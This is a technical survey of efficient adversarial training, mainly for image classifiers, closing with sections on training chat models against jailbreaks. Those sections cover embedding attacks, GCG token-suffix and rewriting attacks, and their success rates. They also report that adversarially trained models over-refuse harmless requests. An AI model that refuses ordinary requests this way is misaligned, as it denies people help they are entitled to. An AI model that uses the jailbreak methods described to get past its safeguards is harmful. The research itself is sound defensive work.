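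One-step training can still be a reasonable choice if it occasionally collapses, provided that the user can detect the collapse and start again. Even if LIET failed 63% of the time, repeating it until a run succeeded would take about as long on average as one PGD run. However, detecting a collapse requires a strong enough attack. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during a collapse that ten-step PGD detected. Ten steps are not always enough either. One collapsed run still had 59% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images, but only 26% under 50-step PGD on the test images and 8% under AutoAttack.

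## Must every example be attacked in every epoch?

One-step methods shorten the attack on every image. Another way to save time is to run the full attack on fewer images, or during only part of training. Running a ten-step attack on a quarter of each mini-batch instead of all of it reduces an update from 11 passes to 3.5. The network trains on the remaining images without perturbations, so the loss is mixed.

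### Choosing images by margin or by gradient

In December 2025, Ye and colleagues proposed using the network's current weights to choose which images to attack in each mini-batch.

1. Run the network on the whole mini-batch and compute each image's margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label.
2. Give each image a selection weight of 1 / |margin|, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.
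3. Draw a quarter of the images at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights.
4. Attack the selected images with ten steps of PGD, using a budget of 8/255.
5. Update the network on the average adversarial loss over the selected images plus λ times the average clean loss over the whole mini-batch.

Suppose four images have margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and −4. Their selection weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so a single draw picks them with probabilities of 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. The formula ignores the sign of the margin, so an image misclassified by a wide margin is as unlikely to be chosen as one classified correctly by the same margin. Selection therefore favors images near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the network's answer.

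A second version computes the gradient of each image's clean loss with respect to the network's weights and is more likely to select images whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the average for the mini-batch. It never selects an image whose gradient points against the average. Both versions choose at random for the first two epochs, because an untrained network's margins and gradients give little information about which images matter.

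| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40-step PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.27% | 11.55% | 98.98% | 0.00% |
| PGD on every image | 78.73% | 38.02% | 97.78% | 91.14% |
| PGD on 25%, chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% | 98.11% | 91.25% |
| PGD on 25%, chosen by gradient | 73.48% | 32.19% | 98.26% | 90.77% |
| PGD on 25%, chosen at random | 71.28% | 30.23% | 97.37% | 88.98% |

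On CIFAR-10, selecting images by margin beat attacking every image with PGD by 2.2 points, while selecting by gradient did little better than selecting at random. But the full PGD baseline is weak. Ye and colleagues' 18-layer network had 38% accuracy under attack, while Pan and Yao's networks of the same depth, also trained with PGD on every image, had 44% under AutoAttack, a much harder test. The result for random selection is also odd, because its clean accuracy is seven points below that of full PGD, although attacking fewer images normally raises clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs and don't report the value of λ.

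Their description of the experiments includes tests with AutoAttack, but the tables contain only results under 40-step PGD. Several methods described earlier improved under PGD but got worse under AutoAttack, so it is unclear whether margin selection matches full PGD training.

### Why the clock shows a smaller saving

Ye and colleagues report that training on CIFAR-10 took 198.53 minutes with selection and 255.62 minutes with PGD on every image. This is a 1.29-fold reduction, a saving of 22%, though they call it nearly twofold.

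Counting passes predicts a much larger speedup than the one measured. Attacking a quarter of the images takes 2.5 passes, training on them takes 0.25, and computing the clean loss on the whole mini-batch takes 1, for a total of 3.75. Full PGD takes 11 passes, or 2.9 times as many. If an attack step counts as two-thirds of a training pass, the predicted ratio falls to 2.6, which is still twice the measured ratio.

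The gap probably exists partly because the attack still runs ten steps one after another, only with fewer images in each. A GPU that is no longer fully occupied needs more than a quarter of the time to do a quarter of the work. If a pass on the smaller group took 69% as long as a pass on the whole mini-batch, that alone would account for the measured times.

Fixed tasks outside the passes, such as loading images and testing the network, could have the same effect. To explain the whole gap, they would have to take about 169 of the 256 minutes, which seems too much unless the times include regular robustness tests. The paper also doesn't specify which version it timed. Gradient selection could use up much of the time saved by the shorter attack, because it needs a separate weight gradient for every image, whereas ordinary training computes only their sum.

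Reducing computation can shorten training time when the network is large enough to keep the GPU busy. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, sped up TRADES on a wide 34-layer network that normally took 45 hours to train. They predicted a 2.3-fold speedup from a count of the computation and measured 2.2. With fewer attack steps, the predicted speedup rose to 3.7 but the measured speedup rose only to 3.0, because fixed work made up more of the total.

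### Does it matter which images the program attacks?

Ye and colleagues found a ten-point gap between margin and random selection, but Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) found almost none in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*. Before training, they split the training images into two groups, then attacked one group in every epoch and never attacked the other. To rank the images by difficulty, they first trained an ordinary network and averaged its prediction uncertainty for each image over the epochs.

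The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for attacking the hardest images first with seven-step PGD. The budget limits the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5, so the accuracies are not comparable with those for a budget of 8/255 per pixel. The last row follows from the formula for partial attacks.

| Attacked images out of 50,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
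|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 52.1% | 59.1% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| Clean accuracy | 91.9% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.2% |
| Passes per update | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8 |

Attacking only half the images lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points and would cut the passes through the network by 44%. Attacking randomly chosen images worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class part of ImageNet. Attacking the easiest images first gave clearly worse results. Losch and colleagues suggest that variety among the attacked images matters more than closeness to the decision boundary.

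This is better evidence than Ye and colleagues' comparison because it uses AutoAttack and several data sets. Ye and colleagues also made a new random choice in every mini-batch instead of keeping a fixed random group. Choosing a quarter of the images per epoch this way covers 94% of them within ten epochs, so their random selection should have had an advantage over a fixed group, which makes its poor result harder to explain. Until someone repeats the comparison under AutoAttack, random selection is a sensible default, and it needs no preliminary training run.

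Another approach drops the unselected images altogether. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, look for a small weighted set of images (a *coreset*) whose combined gradient is close to that of the whole training set. If four images have the gradients (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), counting one image from each pair twice gives the same sum as all four. The program attacks every image, computes the gradients at the attacked images and searches greedily for the coreset. To save time, it uses only the last layer's gradients and selects whole mini-batches instead of single images.

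The coreset becomes outdated as the weights change, so the program must repeat the selection, typically after more than 15 epochs. In between, it trains only on attacked images from the coreset, and the loss has no clean term. The table compares the results with those from training on all the data.

| Training and data set | Images kept | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
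| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 293 → 148 | −2.5 points | +3.8 points |
| PGD, SVHN | 30% | 389 → 126 | +0.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Perceptual attack, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 1,683 → 787 | −2.9 points | −1.9 points |
| One-step attack, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 31 → 16 | −3.7 points | +0.3 points |

The perceptual attack limits the visual difference between the original and altered images, as measured by another network, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. The robust accuracy in its row is an average over five kinds of attack not used in training, while in the other rows the test attack resembles the training attack. The last row shows that selection can be combined with a one-step attack, which is useful because they save time in different ways.

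Clean accuracy fell in three of the four cases but rose slightly when Losch and colleagues left half the images clean. Dropping an image removes both its clean loss and its adversarial loss, so the network learns less about ordinary images, but each update avoids the clean pass.

*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) keeps the clean images. It runs one simple attack on the whole training set to find the images that are easiest to fool, then attacks only those during training. It reports comparable robustness with training 2 to 3.5 times as fast. *Adversarial training with informed data selection* (2023) attacks every image it draws, then updates the weights using only the most relevant clean and attacked images. This saves little when the attack has many steps. With ten steps and a clean term, the attack accounts for 10 of the 12 passes, and the method still runs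 all ten.

### When unattacked images remain vulnerable

Robustness spreads from attacked images to those that were not attacked, but unevenly. Losch and colleagues showed this by attacking only one class of CIFAR-10 during training and then testing all ten. A model trained without any attacks had robust accuracy close to zero on every class.

| Test images | Only cars attacked | Only cats attacked | Every class attacked |
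|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 94% | 61% | 85% |
| Trucks | 35% | 53% | 81% |
| Cats | 3% | 50% | 41% |
| Deer | 6% | 16% | 60% |

Attacking only cats during training gave the other nine classes an average robust accuracy of 37.8%, about half of what they reach when every class is attacked. Attacking only cars gave the other classes 17.1%. Even trucks gained more robustness from attacks on cats than from attacks on cars, so resemblance between classes is a poor guide to which class to attack. Attacking classes that are hard to classify generally makes the others more robust. Cars did better when they were the only attacked class, perhaps because the network learned to treat a perturbation as evidence for "car".

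The protection also shrinks as perturbations grow. When Losch and colleagues halved the perturbation budget, unattacked classes had between 28% and 59% robust accuracy, depending on which class they attacked during training. When they doubled the original budget, the range was 3% to 14%. Leaving out whole classes is therefore dangerous, while a random selection at least includes some images of every class.

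Training can also collapse when only a small share of the hardest images is attacked. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 per pixel, attacking only the hardest 10% of images led to 0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Using more and smaller attack steps helped but did not fully solve the problem. Training did not collapse when the same number of random or easy images was attacked. The collapse resembles catastrophic overfitting, although the attack took several steps.

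The weight on the attacked images also matters. In another experiment, Losch and colleagues attacked 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then kept the network's features and trained a new classifier on them for CIFAR-10. With equal weight on every image, the adversarial share was about 10%, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8%. When they raised the weight of the attacked classes until the share reached 50%, robust accuracy rose to 30%. Even larger weights made the network more robust on CIFAR-10 but less robust on the CIFAR-100 classes that were never attacked in training. Training that attacks few images may therefore need a larger λ in Kurakin and colleagues' form of the loss, and the best value depends on what the network will be used for.

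### Fast AdvProp: a few attacks for better clean accuracy

*Fast AdvProp* uses fewer passes than AdvProp's seven. It attacks a random 20% of the images with one step and leaves the rest clean. An epoch then takes 1.2 times as much computation as in ordinary training, so Mei and colleagues cut the number of epochs from 105 to 87 to keep the total the same as in ordinary training.

They also use the attack's backward pass to train on the noisy images from which the attack starts. Since each selected image appears twice, once with noise and once attacked, they halve the weight of each version. Reusing the pass created a new form of label leaking through batch normalisation. The network classified 88.0% of attacked training images correctly but only 73.3% of clean ones. Shuffling the attacked images between GPUs, so that each image had different neighbours in the attack and in training, removed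 the leak.

| Training on ImageNet | Computation | Clean accuracy | Error score on corrupted images (lower is better) | Accuracy on drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5 | 36.3% |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0 | 42.3% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4 | 38.2% |

Fast AdvProp keeps about a third of AdvProp's benefit. None of these tests involves an attacker. Attacking more images did not help when total computation was fixed. Attacking half the images left enough computation for only 70 epochs, and clean accuracy dropped to 75.4%.

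### Giving each image its own number of steps

The number of attack steps can also vary from image to image. BulletTrain, by Hua and colleagues, sorts images into three groups. An image is misclassified if the model gets it wrong even without an attack, boundary if the model gets it wrong only under attack, and robust if the model gets it right even under attack.

One experiment tested which groups of images need to be attacked by training a small MNIST network with the number of attack steps set to zero for one group at a time. Seven steps for every image gave 90.6% robust accuracy. Without attacks on boundary images, accuracy stayed below 40%. Skipping attacks on the robust images lowered the best result to 89.2%, while skipping them on the misclassified images raised it by about one percentage point.

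That experiment used a ten-step attack to sort the images, which in practice would use up the computation the method is meant to save. BulletTrain therefore estimates the groups from the predictions on clean images, which TRADES computes anyway. It identifies misclassified images directly and ranks the others by how decisively the network favours some labels over others. It divides the ranking using the average share of attacked images that the network classified correctly in recent mini-batches, reduced slightly as a safety margin.

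On CIFAR-10, about 28% of images counted as boundary images and received ten steps, 54% counted as robust and received two, and 18% were misclassified and received none. This gives 3.9 steps per image on average.

| Training with TRADES | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps for every image | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1× |
| Ten for boundary, two for robust | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2× |
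| Ten for boundary, none for robust | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7× |
| Three for boundary, two for robust | 86.66% | 55.93% | 3.0× |
| Two for every image | 85.43% | 50.56% | 3.0× |

Removing the last two steps from the robust images lowered robust accuracy by more than four points. An image that resists attack now can become vulnerable after later updates, and some boundary images are put in the wrong group. The methods in the bottom two rows took equally long to train, but the one with varied steps had over five points higher robust accuracy. Under 100-step PGD with ten restarts, the two-step version of BulletTrain matched full TRADES at 54.3%, though the paper has no AutoAttack results.

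Ye and colleagues describe a related method, ATES, which stops the attack early for individual images. They object that it may attack hard images too weakly. Stopping early saves computation only if the program removes finished images from the mini-batch, and the attacks on the remaining images must still run their steps in order.

### Starting the attacks later

The weights change most at the start of training, so early adversarial examples soon lose their relevance. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on clean images alone for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 of about 150,000 updates. Compared with attacking from the start, these delays changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but the longer ones lowered accuracy against large one-step perturbations by up to 4 points. Even the longest delay reduced computation, measured in passes through the network, by only 9%, because they attacked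 just half of each mini-batch, with one step.

Delaying the attacks saves much more when each attack takes ten steps. Gupta and colleagues train on clean images until the loss levels off, then switch entirely to attacked ones. The switch is automatic and happens when the training loss comes within a set percentage of its average over the preceding epochs. The table compares this method with attacking from the first epoch. It reports robust accuracy against PGD with the same number of steps as in training.

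| Network and data set | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 → 7.8 | 86.8% → 87.9% | 48.5% → 49.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, stopped early | 10.9 → 4.1 | 87.1% → 87.9% | 49.2% → 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 → 1.6 | 73.8% → 72.8% | 37.0% → 40.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 44.2% → 46.6% | 15.2% → 15.2% |
| Small network, MNIST | 2.2 → 1.9 | 98.2% → 98.2% | 91.4% → 91.9% |

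The training times imply that the WideResNet switched after roughly 86 of its 155 epochs. Relative to the whole run, this delay is far longer than any Kurakin and colleagues tried, yet robust accuracy did not fall. The data sets, networks and attacks all differ, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Part of Gupta and colleagues' gain may also come from a reduction in robust overfitting. For the ResNet-18, stopping early without a delay gave 40.6% robust accuracy, about the same as the delay alone.

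The switch from clean to adversarial training has to come before the learning rate drops, which happened after epoch 100 in the CIFAR experiments. After the drop, updates are too small for the network to adapt fully to attacked images, and both clean and robust accuracy suffer. Adding a short adversarial phase at the low learning rate after ordinary training is therefore not enough. Delaying the switch also saves less time on a shorter schedule. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the number of epochs, the delay cut training time by 28%, from 9.5 hours to 6.8, compared with 47% on the full schedule.

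The attack can also grow stronger gradually. In curriculum adversarial training, which Cai, Liu and Song proposed in 2018, the number of PGD steps rises as training progresses. If it rose evenly from zero to ten, the average update would take 6 passes, compared with 11 when every attack uses ten steps. Gupta and colleagues note that the method was meant to improve accuracy, not speed. They also cite later researchers who argue that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, and that a schedule should instead track how close the attack has come to the maximum loss.

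## What does adversarial training cost for large image models and language models?

Researchers tested most of these savings on CIFAR-10's tiny images. Adversarial training on ImageNet's much larger photographs at first took a cluster of GPUs. Harini Kannan and colleagues used 53 P100 GPUs for adversarial logit pairing in 2018, and Cihang Xie and colleagues used 128 of the faster V100s in 2019. "Free" training then needed four P100s, though with a perturbation budget of only 2/255.

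### Training on a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used the computation they saved to train much larger networks on much more data. Their method, AdvXL, has a long, computationally light first stage and a short, computationally intensive second one.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, and its computation grows with the number of patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels wide has 196 patches, and the same image shrunk to 112 pixels has 49. In its first stage, AdvXL trains on shrunken images with one attack step, which takes two passes, and in its second stage it uses full-size images with three steps, which take four passes. An image in the first stage has a quarter of the patches and needs half the passes, so it takes about an eighth of the computation of an image in the second.

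The table shows how each choice affects a base-size transformer trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The first stage lasted 200 epochs and the second 20.

| First stage | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, one step | 224 pixels, three steps | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 112 pixels, one step | 224 pixels, three steps | 73.0% | 52.5% |
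| 112 pixels, three steps | 224 pixels, three steps | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, one step | 224 pixels, one step | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 112 pixels, one step | None | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Extra attack steps in the first stage doubled its computation but added no robustness. The second stage raised robust accuracy by 13 points. When Wang, Li and colleagues spent the same computation on a longer first stage instead, the results were much worse.

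Most images on the web have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL uses a pretrained text network, whose weights stay fixed, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching image, and the attack alters the image to make the two lists less similar. Using captions let Wang, Li and colleagues compare networks and data sets of very different sizes.

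| Network | Training images | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K added (13 million) | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K added, longer training | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
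| Huge | ImageNet-21K added, longer training | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | LAION-400M added (400 million) | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | DataComp-1B added (1.3 billion) | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from the large network to the huge one more than tripled the computation and raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points. Adding ImageNet-21K to the training images raised it by 1.4 points with no extra computation. The huge network was clearly better than the large one only with the additional training images.

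The largest network had a billion weights. It trained on 5.12 billion images 84 pixels wide with two attack steps, then on 45 million larger images with three. The larger images were under 1% of the total but took about 9% of the computation, counting patches per image and passes through the network. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the previous best.

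This took 12 times as much computation as the previous best. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken another 20 times as much. It's unclear from the record how much the two-stage schedule helps, because the network was also larger and had about a thousand times as many images available. Researchers still use these networks. For example, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests them as the image-reading part of models that also handle text.

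### How far more computation goes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether enough computation could solve CIFAR-10. Because the data set has only 50,000 training images, they added millions of synthetic ones from image generators. They trained with TRADES and a ten-step attack, and estimated that each update took nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, or 8.7 times by the finer count given earlier.

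They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. With the best images, the network and the data should grow at nearly the same rate, according to the formula. If computation grows tenfold, the network should have about 3 times as many weights and train on about 3.3 times as many images.

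The previous record, 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, came from a network with 267 million weights, which was too large for its data according to the formula. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59% and needs less than a third of the computation to run once trained. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct synthetic ones. It reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy, and its training took over 10²¹ operations. By their formula for computation, the previous record took about 2 × 10²⁰, so going from 71.59% to 73.71% took roughly five times as much computation or more.

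The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. That estimate extrapolates to a billion times the computation of the study's largest run, so it could be wrong by a wide margin.

The 90% ceiling has some independent support. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. If people can classify all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the picture unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of another class. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to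 96.5%. So the usual assumption that a budget of 8/255 leaves the correct label unchanged fails for about 7% of test images when the attacked network is this robust.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

The most robust CIFAR-10 network published so far appears to be a vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). They trained it with TRADES, using a ten-step attack and 50 million synthetic images, on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI chips. The hours in the table are calculated from their training speeds, assuming an epoch means 50,000 images.

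| Network | Epochs | Hours | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 2.6 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Base | 6,000 | 7.9 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large | 2,000 | 8.5 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Large | 10,000 | 43 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

After 6,000 epochs, the base network did slightly better than the large one trained for a similar time, consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' advice to train smaller networks for longer. Synthetic images mattered more than training time. In 1,000-epoch runs with the base network, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic.

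RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, does not include this result and ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. It also lists MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, which scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. The network with the highest AutoAttack score is therefore not the most robust. For comparison, RobustBench gives Mądry and colleagues' network 44.04%.

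With so much data, the weight in the loss mattered less than in the earlier experiments. When Wu and colleagues raised the TRADES coefficient β from 2 to 6 on the base network, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 71.22% to 70.69%. Robustness was highest at β = 3, although a difference of a few tenths of a point could be chance. A weight chosen for a small network without synthetic data may therefore be too high for a larger network trained with plenty of it.

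### Why attacks on text take longer

An attack on an image can brighten a pixel by any small amount, but an attack on a language model's prompt has to change whole tokens. Gradients can suggest which tokens to replace, but the attack still has to run the model on many candidate prompts to find out which works best.

R2D2, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, trains language models against this kind of search. For each harmful request, it takes five search steps and tests 512 candidates in each. Each step also needs one forward and one backward pass to generate the candidates, so the total is 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes per request.

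A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. A faster attack alters these numbers directly with ordinary PGD. The altered embeddings usually match no real text, but training can still use them. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020) had already used this method in models that combine images and text, attacking embeddings during only the last 75,000 of 500,000 updates to save time. If each attacked update took three passes, for example, this schedule would take 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with three times if every update were attacked.

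In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used embedding attacks to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. They tested two methods, CAT and CAPO, which use different losses. Both take ten attack steps and train only LoRA's added matrices. The table counts each forward run and each backward run separately.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
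|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack changes | Tokens | Embeddings | Embeddings |
| Runs per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacked requests per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| All requests per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Runs in the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At these speeds, R2D2 would take 36 days on a single A100 GPU, and CAT would take 42 minutes. Xhonneux and colleagues say that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. The reduction is 299 times for CAPO and about 700 times for CAT.

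Part of this gap comes from shorter training. CAT makes fewer updates and attacks fewer requests in each, for a total of about 6,200 attacks compared with R2D2's 64,000. If R2D2 kept its schedule but switched to ten-step embedding attacks, it would need about 2.4 million runs, or 68 times fewer. This is a better estimate of the savings from changing the attack alone.

CAT also limits the extra computation, because seven out of eight requests in each batch are ordinary ones that it doesn't attack. By the same count, an update takes about 2.4 times as many runs as ordinary training on the same 64 requests. CAPO attacks every request, so its updates take six times as many runs as they would without attacks.

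A single attack step would remove most of that extra computation. Xhonneux and colleagues tried it with CAPO on Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights. Before training, GCG attacks, which search for a string of tokens to add to a request, succeeded on 70% of harmful requests. One-step training cut this to 7.5% and ten-step training to 17.5%. The one-step version lost slightly more accuracy on general knowledge questions (2.5 points compared with 1.4). The two versions differed by only four successful attacks out of 40 requests, and the test did not include other kinds of attack. Weak tests failed to detect catastrophic overfitting in image models, so this result needs a broader check.

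Attacks can also change the model's hidden activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). Like an embedding attack, this one follows gradients and needs no search through candidate prompts.

### Balancing refusal and usefulness

The loss for a chat model has the same basic structure as the mixed loss for images, with one part for attacked inputs and one for ordinary ones. CAT minimises:

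0.5 · [−log P(refusal | attacked request)] + 0.5 · log P(harmful answer | attacked request) + 1 · [−log P(good answer | ordinary request)]

P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The first term rewards refusing a harmful request under attack, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third rewards good answers to ordinary requests. The clean and adversarial terms use the same pictures and labels in image training, but here they use different requests and call for opposite behaviour. A model can therefore do well on one and fail completely on the other.

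The three invented models in the table show why the third term is needed. For simplicity, each answer has a single probability.

| Model | Refusal, attacked request | Harmful answer, attacked request | Good answer, ordinary request | First two terms | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.24 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −1.45 | −0.75 |
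| Refuses nearly everything | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −2.29 | 0.70 |

The selective model has the lowest loss when the usefulness term is included, but without it the model that refuses nearly everything does. Mazeika and colleagues also needed a usefulness term in practice to stop the model from refusing every prompt.

The second term can also dominate the others, because the logarithm falls without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this tended to happen in their early experiments, and that the affected models stopped answering ordinary requests. They therefore added a cut-off at −5, below which further reductions in the term have little effect on the loss.

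R2D2 and latent adversarial training avoid the problem by using −log(1 − P) as the loss for the harmful answer, since this loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, and at a probability of 1% it is about a hundredth as large as that of log P. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried this loss but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

A model trained with a usefulness term can still refuse harmless requests. R2D2 includes such a term, with the same weights as CAT and the same seven ordinary requests for every harmful one. An R2D2-trained model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues had worded like the harmful ones in its training data. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked politely. It had apparently learned to refuse commands, and it also became more willing to answer harmful requests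 when they were polite. The usefulness term preserves helpful answers only for the kinds of request it includes, so the ordinary data should contain harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

CAT did better on this test but did not eliminate the problem. A CAT-trained model based on Phi-3-mini answered 65% of the harmless requests, down from 97.5% before CAT. Another, based on Zephyr, answered 99% of them but refused 217 of 5,700 general knowledge questions, while Zephyr refused none before adversarial training. The R2D2 model refused 308 of these questions.

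CAPO needs no ordinary requests because it compares the model with its original version. Its loss is:

(h − 1 / (2β))²

Here h measures, on a log scale, how much higher the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer are for the attacked model than for the original model without an attack. β is a hyperparameter unrelated to the one in TRADES. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of refusal are about 7 times those of the original model. Raising the odds further increases the loss, so training is less likely to make the model refuse everything. With CAPO, Phi-3-mini still answered 90% of the harmless requests.

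Latent adversarial training also uses the original model, but with ordinary requests. The loss term that keeps the model useful is always computed without an attack. One version penalises changes from the original model's predictions, which the paper finds can better preserve the abilities of more capable models.

### Does robustness carry over to real prompts?

In image models, the test attack usually has the same budget as the training attack. When a language model is trained with an embedding attack, the training inputs are ones that no user can type, so its resistance to real prompts has to be tested separately. The next table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. In the rewriting attack, another language model repeatedly rewords the request. MT-Bench rates the quality of a chat model's answers out of 10.

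| Model | Added tokens | Rewriting | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 |
| Gemma | 70% | 27.5% | 5.76 |
| Gemma with CAT | 5% | 15% | 4.64 |
| Gemma with CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 |
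| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 5% | 10% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.74 |

Training with embedding attacks gave the models some protection against real prompts. Attacks that add tokens became much less successful on all four models, although training had never used them. An attack adapted to each model succeeded every time against Phi-3-mini before training, and never after CAT or CAPO. Training with CAPO's loss but no embedding attacks changed the success rate by at most 2.5 points, so the protection came from the attacks.

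Protection against rewriting was much less reliable. CAT made no difference to Phi-3-mini and little to Mistral-7B, but it worked well on Zephyr. R2D2, which trains on real tokens, did worse than CAT on Zephyr, though the paper gives R2D2's figure as 60% in one place and 40% in another. Training on real prompts of one kind therefore does not ensure protection against another kind either. All the adversarially trained models also scored 0.6 to 1.8 points lower on MT-Bench.

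Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under attacks that add tokens. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models, all versions of Gemma. This is weak evidence that embedding attacks predict how well a new model will resist real prompts.

Gaps are to be expected because replacing one token with another usually moves the embedding much further than the attack could during training. For the models with 7 billion weights, the budget let the attack move each embedding by 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's length. If the old and new tokens' embeddings were equally long and at right angles, the distance between them would be 141% of their length, or about 28 times the smaller budget. To protect against such replacements, training near the original request has to affect the model's behaviour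 far outside the region the attack explored.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why it can. They studied a simplified transformer that learns to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters some of those examples, and showed that training with a larger embedding budget reduces this limit. However, reducing the upper limit does not always reduce the error itself, and a language model is far more complex than the transformer in the proof.

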